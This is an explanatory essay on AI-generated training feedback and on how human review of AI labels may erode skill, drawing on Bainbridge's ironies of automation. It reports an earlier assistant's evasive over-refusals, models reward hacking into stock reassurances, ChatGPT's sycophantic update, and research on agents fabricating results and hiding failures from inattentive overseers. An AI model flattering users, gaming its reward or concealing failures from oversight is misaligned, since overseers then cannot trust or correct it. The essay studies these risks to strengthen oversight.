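# Ironies of automation in human supervision of AI-generated training feedback

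## How AI systems came to grade training examples, and what people still do

AI feedback is training data, or a running score, based on one AI system's judgments of another system's answers. Until about 2022, companies mostly paid people to make these judgments. AI systems now make a large share of them, while people write the grading instructions, decide difficult cases and check the AI's grading. Factories and cockpits went through a similar change decades earlier, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that it erodes the skills people need for the work left to them.

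A language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. At that point it can continue a document but has no particular tendency to be helpful or safe. In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model to behave as they want. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better, and the standard method uses those comparisons.

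### From one judgment to a trained assistant

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, includes two possible replies to a user who asks an assistant for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi. One recommends an app called VeryEasyHack, which does not exist. The other calls the idea an invasion of privacy, advises against it and warns of legal trouble.

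A rater, a person who judges model answers one by one, reads the question and both replies and picks the refusal. That choice, called a preference label, is a single bit of information and has not yet changed the assistant.

Developers collect many thousands of these labels and train a second model on them, the reward model, which takes in a question with an answer and puts out one number. The usual recipe, which *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes for OpenAI's InstructGPT and an early Anthropic assistant, turns a pair of scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula:

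P(refusal preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of refusal − score of app answer))

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Suppose the reward model starts by giving the app answer 1 and the refusal 0 (the numbers are invented). The formula gives a 27% chance that a rater prefers the refusal. The rater did prefer it, so the training procedure adjusts the reward model to raise that chance. If the scores move to 0 for the app answer and 2 for the refusal, the chance becomes 88%. After enough pairs, the reward model gives sensible scores to answers no rater has seen, at least when they resemble the ones raters did see.

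The last step is reinforcement learning. The assistant writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores each one, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The finished assistant should decline to help someone break into the neighbor's wifi, and it may also decline to help with breaking into the neighbor's car, even though no rater judged answers to that request. Developers call the whole method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

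Even here, as Bai and colleagues point out, the score used to train the assistant comes from an AI model, which is itself trained on human labels (typically tens of thousands of them). The raters' habits still affect the assistant. Anthropic's earlier assistant often dodged controversial questions, and the company traced this to its crowdworkers, whose instructions asked only about harm and who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

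### The same pair, judged by a model

Constitutional AI replaced human raters only for judgments about harm. First, a model answered a hostile prompt, critiqued its answer against a written principle, and rewrote it. (The wifi refusal is one of these rewrites.) Anthropic trained a model on the rewritten answers, then had that model produce two answers to each prompt for comparison.

An AI labeler, a model that gives preference labels or grades in place of a person, then got a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, one of 16 written principles picked at random, and the two answers marked A and B. Under one principle, the labeler had to judge which answer was less harmful and choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say.

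The labeler doesn't have to write anything, because software reads the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" as its next word and uses them as the label. If the labeler puts 90% on the wifi refusal, the reward model trains toward 0.9, whereas a rater's choice would have counted as 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, training toward 0.9 stops widening the gap between the two scores at about 2.2, while training toward 1 keeps widening it. Bai and colleagues got much better results from these graded labels than from all-or-nothing ones. When they let the labeler reason in writing first, it put almost all the probability on one answer nearly every time, so they capped its confidence at 60%.

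The rest of the process is the same as described above. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. According to Anthropic's summary of *Constitutional AI* (2022), a list of rules or principles was the only human oversight. That is a fair description of the harmlessness labels but too strong for the whole system, because people made over 40% of the comparisons and wrote 42,496 of the hostile prompts.

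Crowdworkers then compared the finished models in conversation and found the ones trained on AI labels more harmless than the ones trained on human labels. The human labels came from raters who favored evasive replies, but for the final test Anthropic told the crowdworkers to prefer replies that included an explanation. That change of instructions probably accounts for some of the gap.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google made a cleaner comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024, first posted in 2023). They took existing collections of human-labeled pairs and had a large model, PaLM 2 L, label the same pairs from scratch. They then trained one small assistant on each set of labels and asked human evaluators to judge the results. AI labelers sometimes favor an answer because of its position in the list, so the researchers had the model judge every pair in both orders and averaged the two judgments.

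| Human evaluators' verdict | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred over the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful reply preferred over the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

When the evaluators compared the assistant trained on AI labels with the one trained on human labels, they preferred the former 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, neither distinguishable from chance. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining AI and human labels brought no improvement over human labels alone.

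These were small models on short tasks, and the percentages are now out of date. In a variant that remains more relevant, the researchers dropped the reward model and had an AI labeler score each answer from 1 to 10 during training. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, so the shortcut caused no visible loss of quality.

### Grading against a rubric

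By 2026 direct scoring had spread. In several recent systems, the labeler marks a single answer against each item in a rubric, a list of criteria for the task, instead of picking the better of two answers. The training experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with about seven yes-or-no criteria each. Experts had curated the criteria, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers. Grading 50 training steps cost about $12.

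*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on a large commercial model, says that simple rules and test cases grade tasks that are easy to verify, such as code that either runs or fails. For tasks that are hard to verify, where developers had traditionally relied on extensive human labeling, DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model. Instead, the model in training grades the answers itself against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its grading. DeepSeek then merges more than ten specialist models into one by training the final model to match their outputs, so the training signal at that stage also comes from AI systems.

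DeepSeek writes that the method needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations" but doesn't say how many. NVIDIA's model page for DeepSeek-V4-Pro lists the collection and labeling methods for the training data as "Undisclosed". These documents show that AI grading dominates the hard-to-verify part of the training, but not what share of the training signal originated with people.

Other teams put more AI models between the human and the assistant. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that writes long research reports. A strong model first scored sample reports against rubrics, those scores were used to train a cheaper judge model, and the judge became the "primary reward provider" for reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models score each answer independently and the grader is trained on the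 median score, so a human rater who disagreed with the grader would be disagreeing with a summary of other models' scores.

### The work left to people

Someone has to decide what instructions to give the labeler. Bai and colleagues say they chose their 16 principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way, for research purposes, and thought a wider group of people should redo them. Rubrics require more of this work because each prompt may need its own criteria. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to do some of this work by writing the rubrics. The model is rewarded when its criteria rank the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. An AI judge also scores the rubrics for quality, but the human comparisons are the only part of the reward based directly on people's opinions of the reports.

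People's second job is to decide hard and disputed cases. When an AI labeler is nearly undecided between two answers, putting 52% on one and 48% on the other, a developer can send the pair to a reviewer, a person who checks an AI labeler's work or decides the cases it passes on. Routing systems make this choice case by case, often based on the labeler's confidence. However, difficult cases do not always reach a person. The Step-DeepResearch team found that strong AI models agreed less with one another, and with human experts, about answers that only partly satisfied a criterion. It therefore adopted a stricter rule that gives an answer no credit unless it fully satisfies the criterion, which removed the disputed middle category from the reward without anyone having to judge those cases.

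People also check samples of AI labels against human judgment. Lee and colleagues measured how often the AI labeler's choice matched the human one on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task. For summaries, they kept only pairs that the human raters had judged with high confidence. This reduces noise in the measurement, but it excludes the pairs that the AI labeler is most likely to get wrong or that a second person is most likely to judge differently.

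The fourth job is to judge the finished model. For Constitutional AI, crowdworkers made about 18,400 comparisons between 24 versions of the assistants. Such comparisons can reveal a flaw in the reward, because an assistant can learn to score higher with its reward model without getting better. Bai and colleagues saw this in models they had trained too long, which began telling people who sent hostile prompts "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

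All of this requires prompts, tasks and worked examples, many of which people still produce. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models.

### One company's annotators

Companies seldom publish who does this work or how many people do it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, is a partial exception, mostly because of leaks. It employed its annotators directly as "AI tutors". On September 12, 2025, it emailed its generalist tutors that it was shrinking their team. Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025), relaying a Business Insider report, put the number dismissed at 500 or more. The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025) put it at close to 500, a third of the data annotation team, which implies a team of roughly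 1,500. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* said the dismissed tutors would be paid until their contracts ended on November 30.

xAI was still recruiting human labelers. It had added about 700 people to the team since February, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025), and it advertised tutoring work at $45 to $100 an hour. The day after the layoff emails, it announced that it would "immediately" expand its specialist tutors tenfold, hiring in science, finance, medicine, safety and other fields. The episode shows a change in which people do the labeling, but it isn't evidence that AI labelers took over the work of the 500 people laid off.

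The plan has not gone smoothly since. Musk merged xAI with the rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and later job notices carry the names SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI. The company recruited accountants, finance experts, scientists and comedians through the first months of 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported the pause on June 3, adding that rivals typically rely on contractors from outside firms for the same work. The pause was either partial or short, because five days later *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China* (Liang, 2026) reported that the company was recruiting again, this time AI tutors for Chinese.

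That same week a Starlink engineer took charge of the human data team, which still had "hundreds of experts", according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). xAI's announcement gave no starting number, so there is no way to tell whether this is the promised tenfold increase.

The company's job notices give some idea of what it now wants from people. xAI's *Human Data Manager* (2026), posted on August 13, advertises a job paying $100,000 to $186,000 a year for designing tasks and evaluations, checking factual accuracy and improving annotation with the help of AI agents. SpaceXAI's undated *Onboarding & Training Specialist* is for someone to train new tutors and support their "ongoing skill development" so that the human data team can grow quickly.

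## The case that Bainbridge's argument applies to people who supervise AI labels

A trainer can explain a rubric to a new tutor in an afternoon. On Bainbridge's account, the judgment needed to overrule an AI labeler takes much longer to develop, because people gain it by doing a great deal of labeling themselves, and automation takes that work away.

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from the flight deck. Operators had once controlled these processes by hand. Automatic controllers took over the routine work, and the operators stayed to monitor them and step in when something went wrong. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect. Engineers automate to depend less on people, yet the more advanced the control system is, the more crucial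 the operator's contribution may be, even as the operator gets worse at making it.

Bainbridge's five-page paper reports no new experiment. Its argument is a chain of steps, most of which have a recognizable counterpart in training feedback.

### The work nobody could automate

Bainbridge begins with a designer who considers operators unreliable and inefficient and would like to do without them. The designer automates as much as possible and leaves people "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These leftover tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the person who does them. In a plant, the operator has to check that the automatic system is working and, when it isn't, take over or call someone more experienced.

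A developer who sends people the comparisons an AI is least confident about also chooses their work without considering whether it makes a sensible job. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a review of data labeling for AI in education, describes a system called Lapras in which a second model picks out low-confidence AI labels and people redo them. A reviewer in such a system might get a question about drug doses followed by two nearly identical poems, only because the AI's labels for both were low-confidence.

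Bainbridge thought designers' mistakes could also be a major source of operating problems. Anthropic's early labeling instructions are a fair example, since they led crowdworkers to reward evasive answers. An AI labeler will also apply a flawed principle. Confidence-based routing sends reviewers only the cases where the principle leaves the labeler unsure, so bad labels it is confident about go into training without review.

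Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to keep human supervision. Their ultimate goal was to make it "more efficient, transparent, and targeted", and they hoped to concentrate on a small amount of high-quality oversight. Bainbridge's argument challenges the assumption that a company can cut the amount of oversight and keep the quality, which is false if the quality depends on the amount.

### Knowledge that comes from use

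Bainbridge writes that physical skills deteriorate without use, so a once-experienced operator who has since only monitored a process may now be an inexperienced one. An experienced operator moves the process to a new level smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, making the output swing around the target. Raters don't need manual timing to choose between two written answers, so this part of the paper is less relevant to them than what Bainbridge wrote about knowledge.

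Bainbridge argued that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Her example is any school subject you once passed an exam in and haven't thought about since. She also argued that knowledge of how a process behaves develops only through use and feedback on how well it works. People taught it in a classroom without practical exercises will probably not understand much of it, because they have no framework to fit it into, and they won't remember much of it either.

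A rater who compares answers all day learns from specific cases, such as a convincing citation to a source that doesn't exist, or a refusal that scolds someone at length for an innocent question. Written guidelines can warn about both, but someone who has seen a dozen of them will probably spot the next one faster. Raters' standards may also change with practice. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier research on "criteria drift", in which annotators refine their standards as they work. This is a problem for benchmarks, because the first and last answers are judged by different standards, but it is also what one would expect if knowledge of quality grows through use. Criteria drift is still weak support for Bainbridge's argument, because standards can change without improving.

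The condition about feedback fits raters less well. Operators under manual control often learn within seconds whether an action worked. Raters may never learn whether a label was right, and any feedback they get tends to come from a colleague who disagreed or a lead who checked their work. If raters learned little from manual labeling, they won't lose much skill when an AI labeler takes it over.

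Bainbridge also argued that an operator who has to control a plant by hand should be more skilled and less busy than average, because something has usually gone wrong by then. The same holds for a reviewer, who gets the cases a capable model could not settle. Reviewers are also less able than plant operators to keep themselves in practice. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where operators switched the process to manual during the night shift unless management was present. A reviewer can't do that, because the routing software selects the cases.

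### The first reviewers and the ones who replace them

Automation can look safer in its early years than it is. In 1983, former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the systems were "riding on their skills". Later operators would never have run a plant by hand and could not be expected to have the same skills.

A company that automates its labeling today can appoint reviewers who have judged tens of thousands of pairs themselves. If tests show that they catch the AI labeler's mistakes, the company can conclude that the arrangement works. Five years later, the job titles and procedures may be the same, but the reviewers may have learned the work by checking a machine. Testing today's reviewers therefore risks making the system look more reliable than it is, because the tests measure skills that working in the system does not build.

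The people with those skills may not stay long. In September 2025, Business Standard relayed a WIRED report on layoffs at GlobalLogic, a contractor whose raters work on Google's AI. Some workers feared that "they are being set up to replace themselves", and internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was training an AI system that could take over their work. Many of them linked the layoffs to their complaints about pay, job security and conditions, so the report doesn't prove that an AI rater displaced anyone. If an AI rater does replace them, the company will have dismissed the people best placed to notice its mistakes.

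### A picture of what is happening now

Operators on manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Bainbridge called the understanding they built up "working storage". It consists more of conclusions than of raw readings, such as that the temperature is high but will settle because someone cut the heat ten minutes ago. Because working storage takes time to build, an operator who has to take over suddenly can act only on minimal information, however well they know the plant in general.

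During training, an assistant's answers to the same kind of prompt change from week to week. Raters who read its output every day may notice that replies have doubled in length, or that more of them open with a compliment. A reviewer who sees only one pair can judge which answer is better without knowing that both are part of a trend. For example, Anthropic's over-trained models gave stock reassurances to hostile users. A single reply of that sort reads as kind, so a reviewer would have to see several to recognize that the model has learned a formula.

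The analogy is looser here than elsewhere. A reviewer seldom has to act within minutes and can ask for last week's answers before deciding. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not rushed. But reviewers lose the cue to look at earlier answers, because nothing in an isolated pair indicates that last week's are worth reading.

### Who notices when the alarm fails

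Bainbridge relied on a finding from vigilance research that people are poor at watching for events that hardly ever happen. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor for them, and then asked who notices when the alarm isn't working properly. Operators won't, because they stop monitoring a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but she noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

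Automatic control can also hide a fault, because the controller compensates for it and the readings look normal until the controller can no longer compensate.

When a developer routes comparisons by confidence, the labeler's confidence acts as Bainbridge's alarm, and low-confidence comparisons go to a person. This works well when the labeler is wrong and unsure, but when it is wrong and sure, no one is alerted. A week without alerts therefore looks the same whether the labeler is doing well or badly. Spot checks correspond to the operator's log. A reviewer who goes through 200 sampled labels, nearly all of them right, can click "agree" 200 times without reading closely.

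OpenAI had a failure of roughly this kind in 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote afterward that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. But some expert testers had reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off.

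The metrics showed no problem, but some testers had a vague sense that something was wrong. Bainbridge thought people gain this kind of knowledge through practice, and OpenAI released the update despite it. But nobody has shown that the testers' unease came from long practice. The failure also lay partly in how much weight OpenAI gave that unease, since skilled reviewers are of little use if the developer trusts its metrics more.

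### Checking a machine that judges better

Bainbridge saw "a more serious irony" in the fact that the company installed the controller because it does the job better than the operator, and now asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. She concluded that this is "an impossible task". The operator needs special training or special displays to know what correct behavior looks like. If engineers can fully specify the decisions, a computer will also make them faster than a person, taking more factors into account and applying more exact criteria. The person therefore can't verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge in some general way whether its decisions are acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgment wasn't adequate, it is unclear why the person's idea of "acceptable" should be the right one.

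How far Bainbridge's argument applies to an AI labeler depends on why the developer adopted the labeler. If the only reason was that it is cheaper than people, human judgment is still the standard, and a person can supervise it by slowly checking a sample of its labels. Supervision becomes difficult when the developer believes the labeler judges better than people do.

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 AI labels and disagrees with eight. A developer could count these as eight labeler errors or eight human errors, depending on whether they trust the reviewer or the labeler more. If the task is a piece of code, someone can run it to see who is right. For a long report or a delicate refusal, the developer can only gather more opinions from other people, who may share the reviewer's weaknesses, or from other models, which may share the labeler's.

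Bai and colleagues anticipated part of this. They tried AI feedback partly because AI systems already matched or exceeded people on some tasks and would do so on more. They thought AI supervision might work if the supervisor's ability grew along with that of the system it supervised, and if the supervisor "remains aligned with our intended goals and constraints". People have to check that second condition. They also warned that AI feedback further automates decisions and quite possibly obscures them, and makes it easier to deploy systems that people have not thoroughly tested and observed.

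Anthropic's researchers wrote 221 pairs of replies to test whether models could pick the better one. When models began to get well over 90% of them right, the researchers wrote 217 harder pairs. This worked in 2022, when experts could still write questions that were difficult for models. The next round requires people with finer judgment than the last round did, and by Bainbridge's argument, automation reduces the supply of such people.

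### The final irony

Operators at a plant with frequent alarms stay in practice because controlling and thinking about the process is part of their normal day, while operators who hardly ever have to step in get almost no practice. Bainbridge called it "perhaps the final irony" that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

An AI labeler saves a developer the most money when it almost never refers cases to human reviewers. But to keep those reviewers competent, the developer would have to spend some of the savings on practice that produces no labels it needs. A labeler that is often uncertain sends reviewers enough real cases to train them for free.

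Other researchers have since repeated the point. *The ironies of automation… still going strong at 30?* (2012) concludes that the more people depend on technology, the more they need highly skilled and well-practiced people as a last line of defense. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write that using AI may undermine the expertise needed to oversee it, which they call a "central dilemma", and they want deliberate investment in training overseers and maintaining their abilities. Both works build on Bainbridge, so their agreement shows how widely specialists accept her argument but adds little independent evidence for it.

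### Twenty raters and 20,000 comparisons

A made-up example shows how the practice disappears. A company has twenty raters who each judge 1,000 comparisons a week. Of their weekly total of 20,000, 2,000 are hard and 18,000 are ordinary, so a typical rater sees 100 hard cases and 900 ordinary ones.

The company then installs an AI labeler that labels 94% of the comparisons, or 18,800, and people judge the remaining 1,200. The company can keep all twenty raters and give them 60 cases each, or keep only enough staff to judge 1,200 cases at the old speed, which is 1.2 full-time jobs.

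| Arrangement | Cases per person per week | Hard | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI labeler | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Twenty people, randomly chosen cases | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Twenty people, hardest cases | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| One full-time person, hardest cases | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

If the twenty raters stay, each sees far fewer cases. Sixty comparisons a week take under two and a half hours at the old pace, so rating becomes a small part of the job. A new hire needs almost 17 weeks to see as many cases as an earlier rater saw in the first five days. If the cases are chosen at random, the mix stays realistic, but each rater sees six hard cases a week instead of 100. If only the hardest cases are chosen, each rater sees 60 of them, which is still 40% fewer than before, and no longer sees any ordinary cases.

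The one person who remains full-time sees ten times as many hard cases as before. (If hard cases take three times as long, the company needs three or four people, and each sees proportionally fewer.) But this person no longer sees ordinary comparisons, which teach a reviewer what the assistant usually does. Suppose the labeler starts to favor longer answers. In close cases, this bias is hard to distinguish from a reasonable difference of opinion. It would be obvious in a few hundred easy cases where the short answer was plainly better and lost, but the labeler is confident about those and never passes them on. If it is confidently wrong in just 1% of the comparisons it keeps, 188 bad labels a week go into training unreviewed.

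*Intelligent AI Delegation (2026)*, a proposal for how AI agents and people should delegate tasks to one another, applies Bainbridge's argument to this arrangement. As AI agents take over the simple and less subjective work, people handle only complex edge cases and critical failures. They lack the situational awareness that routine work would have given them, but they remain accountable for the results. The proposal presents this as a well-known paradox and offers no measurements.

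The full-time reviewer also no longer has nineteen colleagues who could disagree with a bad decision. When the reviewer leaves, nobody remaining at the company will have done the work recently.

As the labeler improves, people get less practice. At 99%, it leaves 200 comparisons a week, which is ten for each of the twenty people, or one day's work for one person. These figures measure only lost practice. Whether people also lose skill depends on how much practice they need, and 60 cases a week may be plenty.

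### When weak oversight becomes training data

In Bainbridge's plants, a careless operator could miss a fault, but the controller did not learn from the operator's carelessness. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI systems can learn from the carelessness of the people who supervise them. They write about AI agents, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf, such as editing files or running code, and stop now and then to ask for approval.

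Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". In the short run, users who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. Over time, they look for less evidence, consider fewer alternatives and do less of the underlying task, and the skills they need to catch mistakes weaken. Their position paper collects other people's findings and reports no new experiment. Those findings vary in strength. One team interviewed experienced programmers who supervise coding agents. It found that the programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other evidence comes from people's own reports of boredom and fatigue.

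The paper then describes how poor oversight could feed back into training, and how the human rater "can become the exploitable part of the reward channel". A tired user approves a plan because the explanation reads well. The developer counts the approval as a success and trains the agent to get more approvals. The agent becomes more likely to produce confident summaries, interrupt less, and present simplified plans that are easy to skim. The next user finds it harder to notice a problem and approves even faster. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval does not reliably indicate what the developer wants, which is correct action that someone has properly examined.

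The same process could teach an agent which failures users tend to miss. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by fabricating files or giving unsupported results. They suggest that an agent able to predict what an overseer won't inspect could put its problems there.

If an AI labeler supplies the judgments, a tired person's approvals no longer go directly into the reward. But Mitchell and colleagues remark that the economic shift to AI feedback further weakens the idea that human feedback can keep correcting the system.

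People's judgments still affect training indirectly, because developers use them to choose and adjust labelers. If one candidate labeler gets 95% of labels right and explains itself tersely, while another gets 92% right and writes fluent, persuasive explanations, reviewers in good practice would agree with the first more often. But reviewers whose skills have declined would go along with the explanations and agree more often with the second, which would lead the company to adopt it. In the twenty-rater company, the new labeler would then produce 18,800 labels a week, whereas one careless rater used to produce 1,000. This extends the paper's argument to a case it doesn't discuss, and nobody has documented it happening.

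Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorize, often as part of a long plan that is already running. This reply is good for agents but weaker for labels, because the two answers a reviewer compares are much like a page of search results: they don't change, and the reviewer can reread them.

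Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but note that reading an explanation critically takes the same abilities they think AI use weakens, and that users seldom read explanations closely.

### Links that researchers have measured

Some steps in this argument need no experiment. When an AI labeler takes 94% of the comparisons, people judge 94% fewer of them. Bainbridge's argument depends most on the next step, that people's judgment weakens when they practice less. Researchers have studied skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, in doctors and pilots, but the claim that it affects raters still rests on analogy.

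Even in the other professions, the cause is hard to identify. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) distinguish three experts who miss the same error: one who has lost the skill, one who defers to the machine, and one who hasn't followed the current situation. Retraining helps the first but may do nothing for the second, who could have caught the error but trusted the machine. Gan and Gan review evidence from colonoscopy and aviation and conclude that people perform worse without an aid after relying on it routinely, but that none of the studies isolates the reason.

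Deference is the link with the best evidence from labeling itself. *Just Put a Human in the Loop? (2025)* describes a preregistered experiment in which 410 annotators made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks, some of them with a language model's suggestions in view. The suggestions did not make annotators faster, but they made them more confident and shifted the overall pattern of labels strongly toward the model's. A model graded against these labels scored much higher than it did against labels from an ordinary human crowd. A developer who evaluates an AI labeler by how often reviewers approve its output is likely to overestimate it for the same reason.

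Since subjective tasks have no agreed right answer, that experiment can't show that the annotators became less accurate. *Modernizing Ground Truth* summarizes an experiment that comes closer to showing this. When a model's suggested labels were wrong, people who had seen them could do worse than people who hadn't. That is over-reliance, which means following an AI's wrong judgment where the person alone would have done better. Both effects appear as soon as people see the suggestions, so we can't infer from either whether months of reviewing would weaken someone's ability to judge alone.

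User approval has also changed a model for the worse in a documented case. The sycophantic ChatGPT update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI explained that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and it withdrew the update. This supports one half of the feedback loop, in which people's approval changes the model's behavior. The other half, in which using the model makes people worse judges, is not known to have contributed. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer and trust flattering models, so alert users with unimpaired judgment could have given the same thumbs-up. They call the complete loop "potential" and cite no study that traces all of it.

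## The case for sending people only the examples the AI finds hard

There is also a strong argument for the division of work that Bainbridge warned about. People's time is scarce, and they correct far more mistakes when they review labels the AI labeler is unsure of than labels it is confident in. Suppose the twenty-rater company can pay for 1,200 human judgments a week. If people review comparisons the labeler gets right 99% of the time, they can fix at most 12 labels. If they review comparisons it gets right 60% of the time, they can fix up to 480. This benefit is immediate, while Bainbridge's argument concerns how reviewing only the hard comparisons affects people over several years.

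*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats choosing which comparisons people should judge on a limited budget, and which people should judge them, as a problem of experimental design. A common approach is to ask about near-ties. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the same intuition, that the most ambiguous pairs are the informative ones.

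Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the information one human label adds about the score difference between two answers is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the reward model's probability that the first answer wins. That product is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.01 for a pair at 99%, so one label on the even pair adds about as much information as 25 on the lopsided one. But this calculation assumes the 99% is accurate. If the model is confidently wrong about a pair, a human label on that pair is worth much more than the formula implies.

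### RLTHF: finding labels that don't fit

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a system, built mostly at Microsoft, that asks people only about labels it has some reason to suspect. (The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback.)

OpenAI's GPT-4o first labels every pair. The researchers train a reward model on those labels, then use it to score both answers in each of the same pairs and subtract the score of the answer GPT-4o rejected from the score of the one it chose. A large positive gap means the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data. A gap that is near zero or negative means it doesn't, either because the pair has no strong features or because the label contradicts what the reward model learned from other pairs.

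The pairs, sorted by gap, form a falling curve with two bends. Labels before the first bend are mostly right, and labels after the second are the least reliable. At the very bottom, where the reward model disagrees strongly with GPT-4o, the system reverses the label without human review. People start labeling at the edge of that group. The next reward model trains on their labels and on AI-labeled pairs from the more reliable part of the curve. Each human label is repeated four times so that the more numerous AI labels don't outweigh the human ones. After several rounds, the last reward model labels the whole dataset.

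Xu and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4o's labels alone were 74.7% accurate on the dialogues and 78.8% on the summaries. Adding human labels for 6% of the dialogues and 7% of the summaries raised accuracy to 89.6% and 88.0%, which they consider comparable to full human labeling. Each human label brought 15.9 times the improvement of a label on a randomly chosen pair for the dialogues, and 5.3 times for the summaries. Assistants trained on the resulting data did slightly better than those trained on all the human labels, as judged by another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

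However, when the system "asked a person" in this experiment, software looked up the label in an existing dataset, whose labels Xu and colleagues had partly changed. They had trained a reward model on the original raters' labels, reversed the ones that didn't match its predictions (25% of the dialogues and 20% of the summaries), and treated the result as the truth in all their experiments.

They did this because both datasets contain many mistakes, and an assistant trained on the reversed labels did better than one trained on the originals. But the procedure also removes the human judgments that a reward model has most trouble reproducing. The 6–7% figure is the share of labels needed to match a partly machine-made standard, and a team with live raters would probably need a larger share.

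Unlike routing by the labeler's own confidence, RLTHF can catch a label that GPT-4o gave with high confidence if that label conflicts with the others. But it can't catch a mistake that GPT-4o makes consistently. If GPT-4o always favored the longer answer, the reward model would learn to score longer answers higher, and those labels would end up in the trusted part of the curve.

### HyPER: predicting the best mixture

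*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes HyPER, a method from the Allen Institute for AI that is meant to predict how good a reward model each possible mixture of human and AI labels would produce. The method does not rely on the assumption that the examples the AI is unsure about are the right ones to send to people.

For this they built MultiPref, a set of more than 10,000 pairs with labels from both crowdworkers and GPT-4. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the two kinds of label and scored each model on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. They then fit a quadratic regression to predict that score from the kinds of pairs that got human labels, such as how many had long prompts or two similar answers. A developer can use the regression to compare many candidate mixtures without training a reward model for each, and pick the one with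 the highest predicted score.

HyPER's selected mixtures of human and AI labels beat both all-human and all-AI labels by 7–13% on RewardBench. On MultiPref, a mixture with about 37% human labels outperformed the all-human version, according to Miranda's (2024) blog post about the project, *Hybrid preferences*. RewardBench may overstate the method's advantage. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* and found that gains among the top scorers on RewardBench did not reliably carry over to newer tests. In HyPER's other test, where the reward model picks the best of several answers, the advantage was 2–3%.

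Unlike RLTHF, HyPER involved new human work, since the team recruited crowdworkers to label MultiPref. Its tests on other collections, including HelpSteer2 and AlpacaFarm, reused existing labels. Even in MultiPref, people labeled every pair before the router chose which of their labels to use, so the saving in human effort was simulated, as it was in RLTHF.

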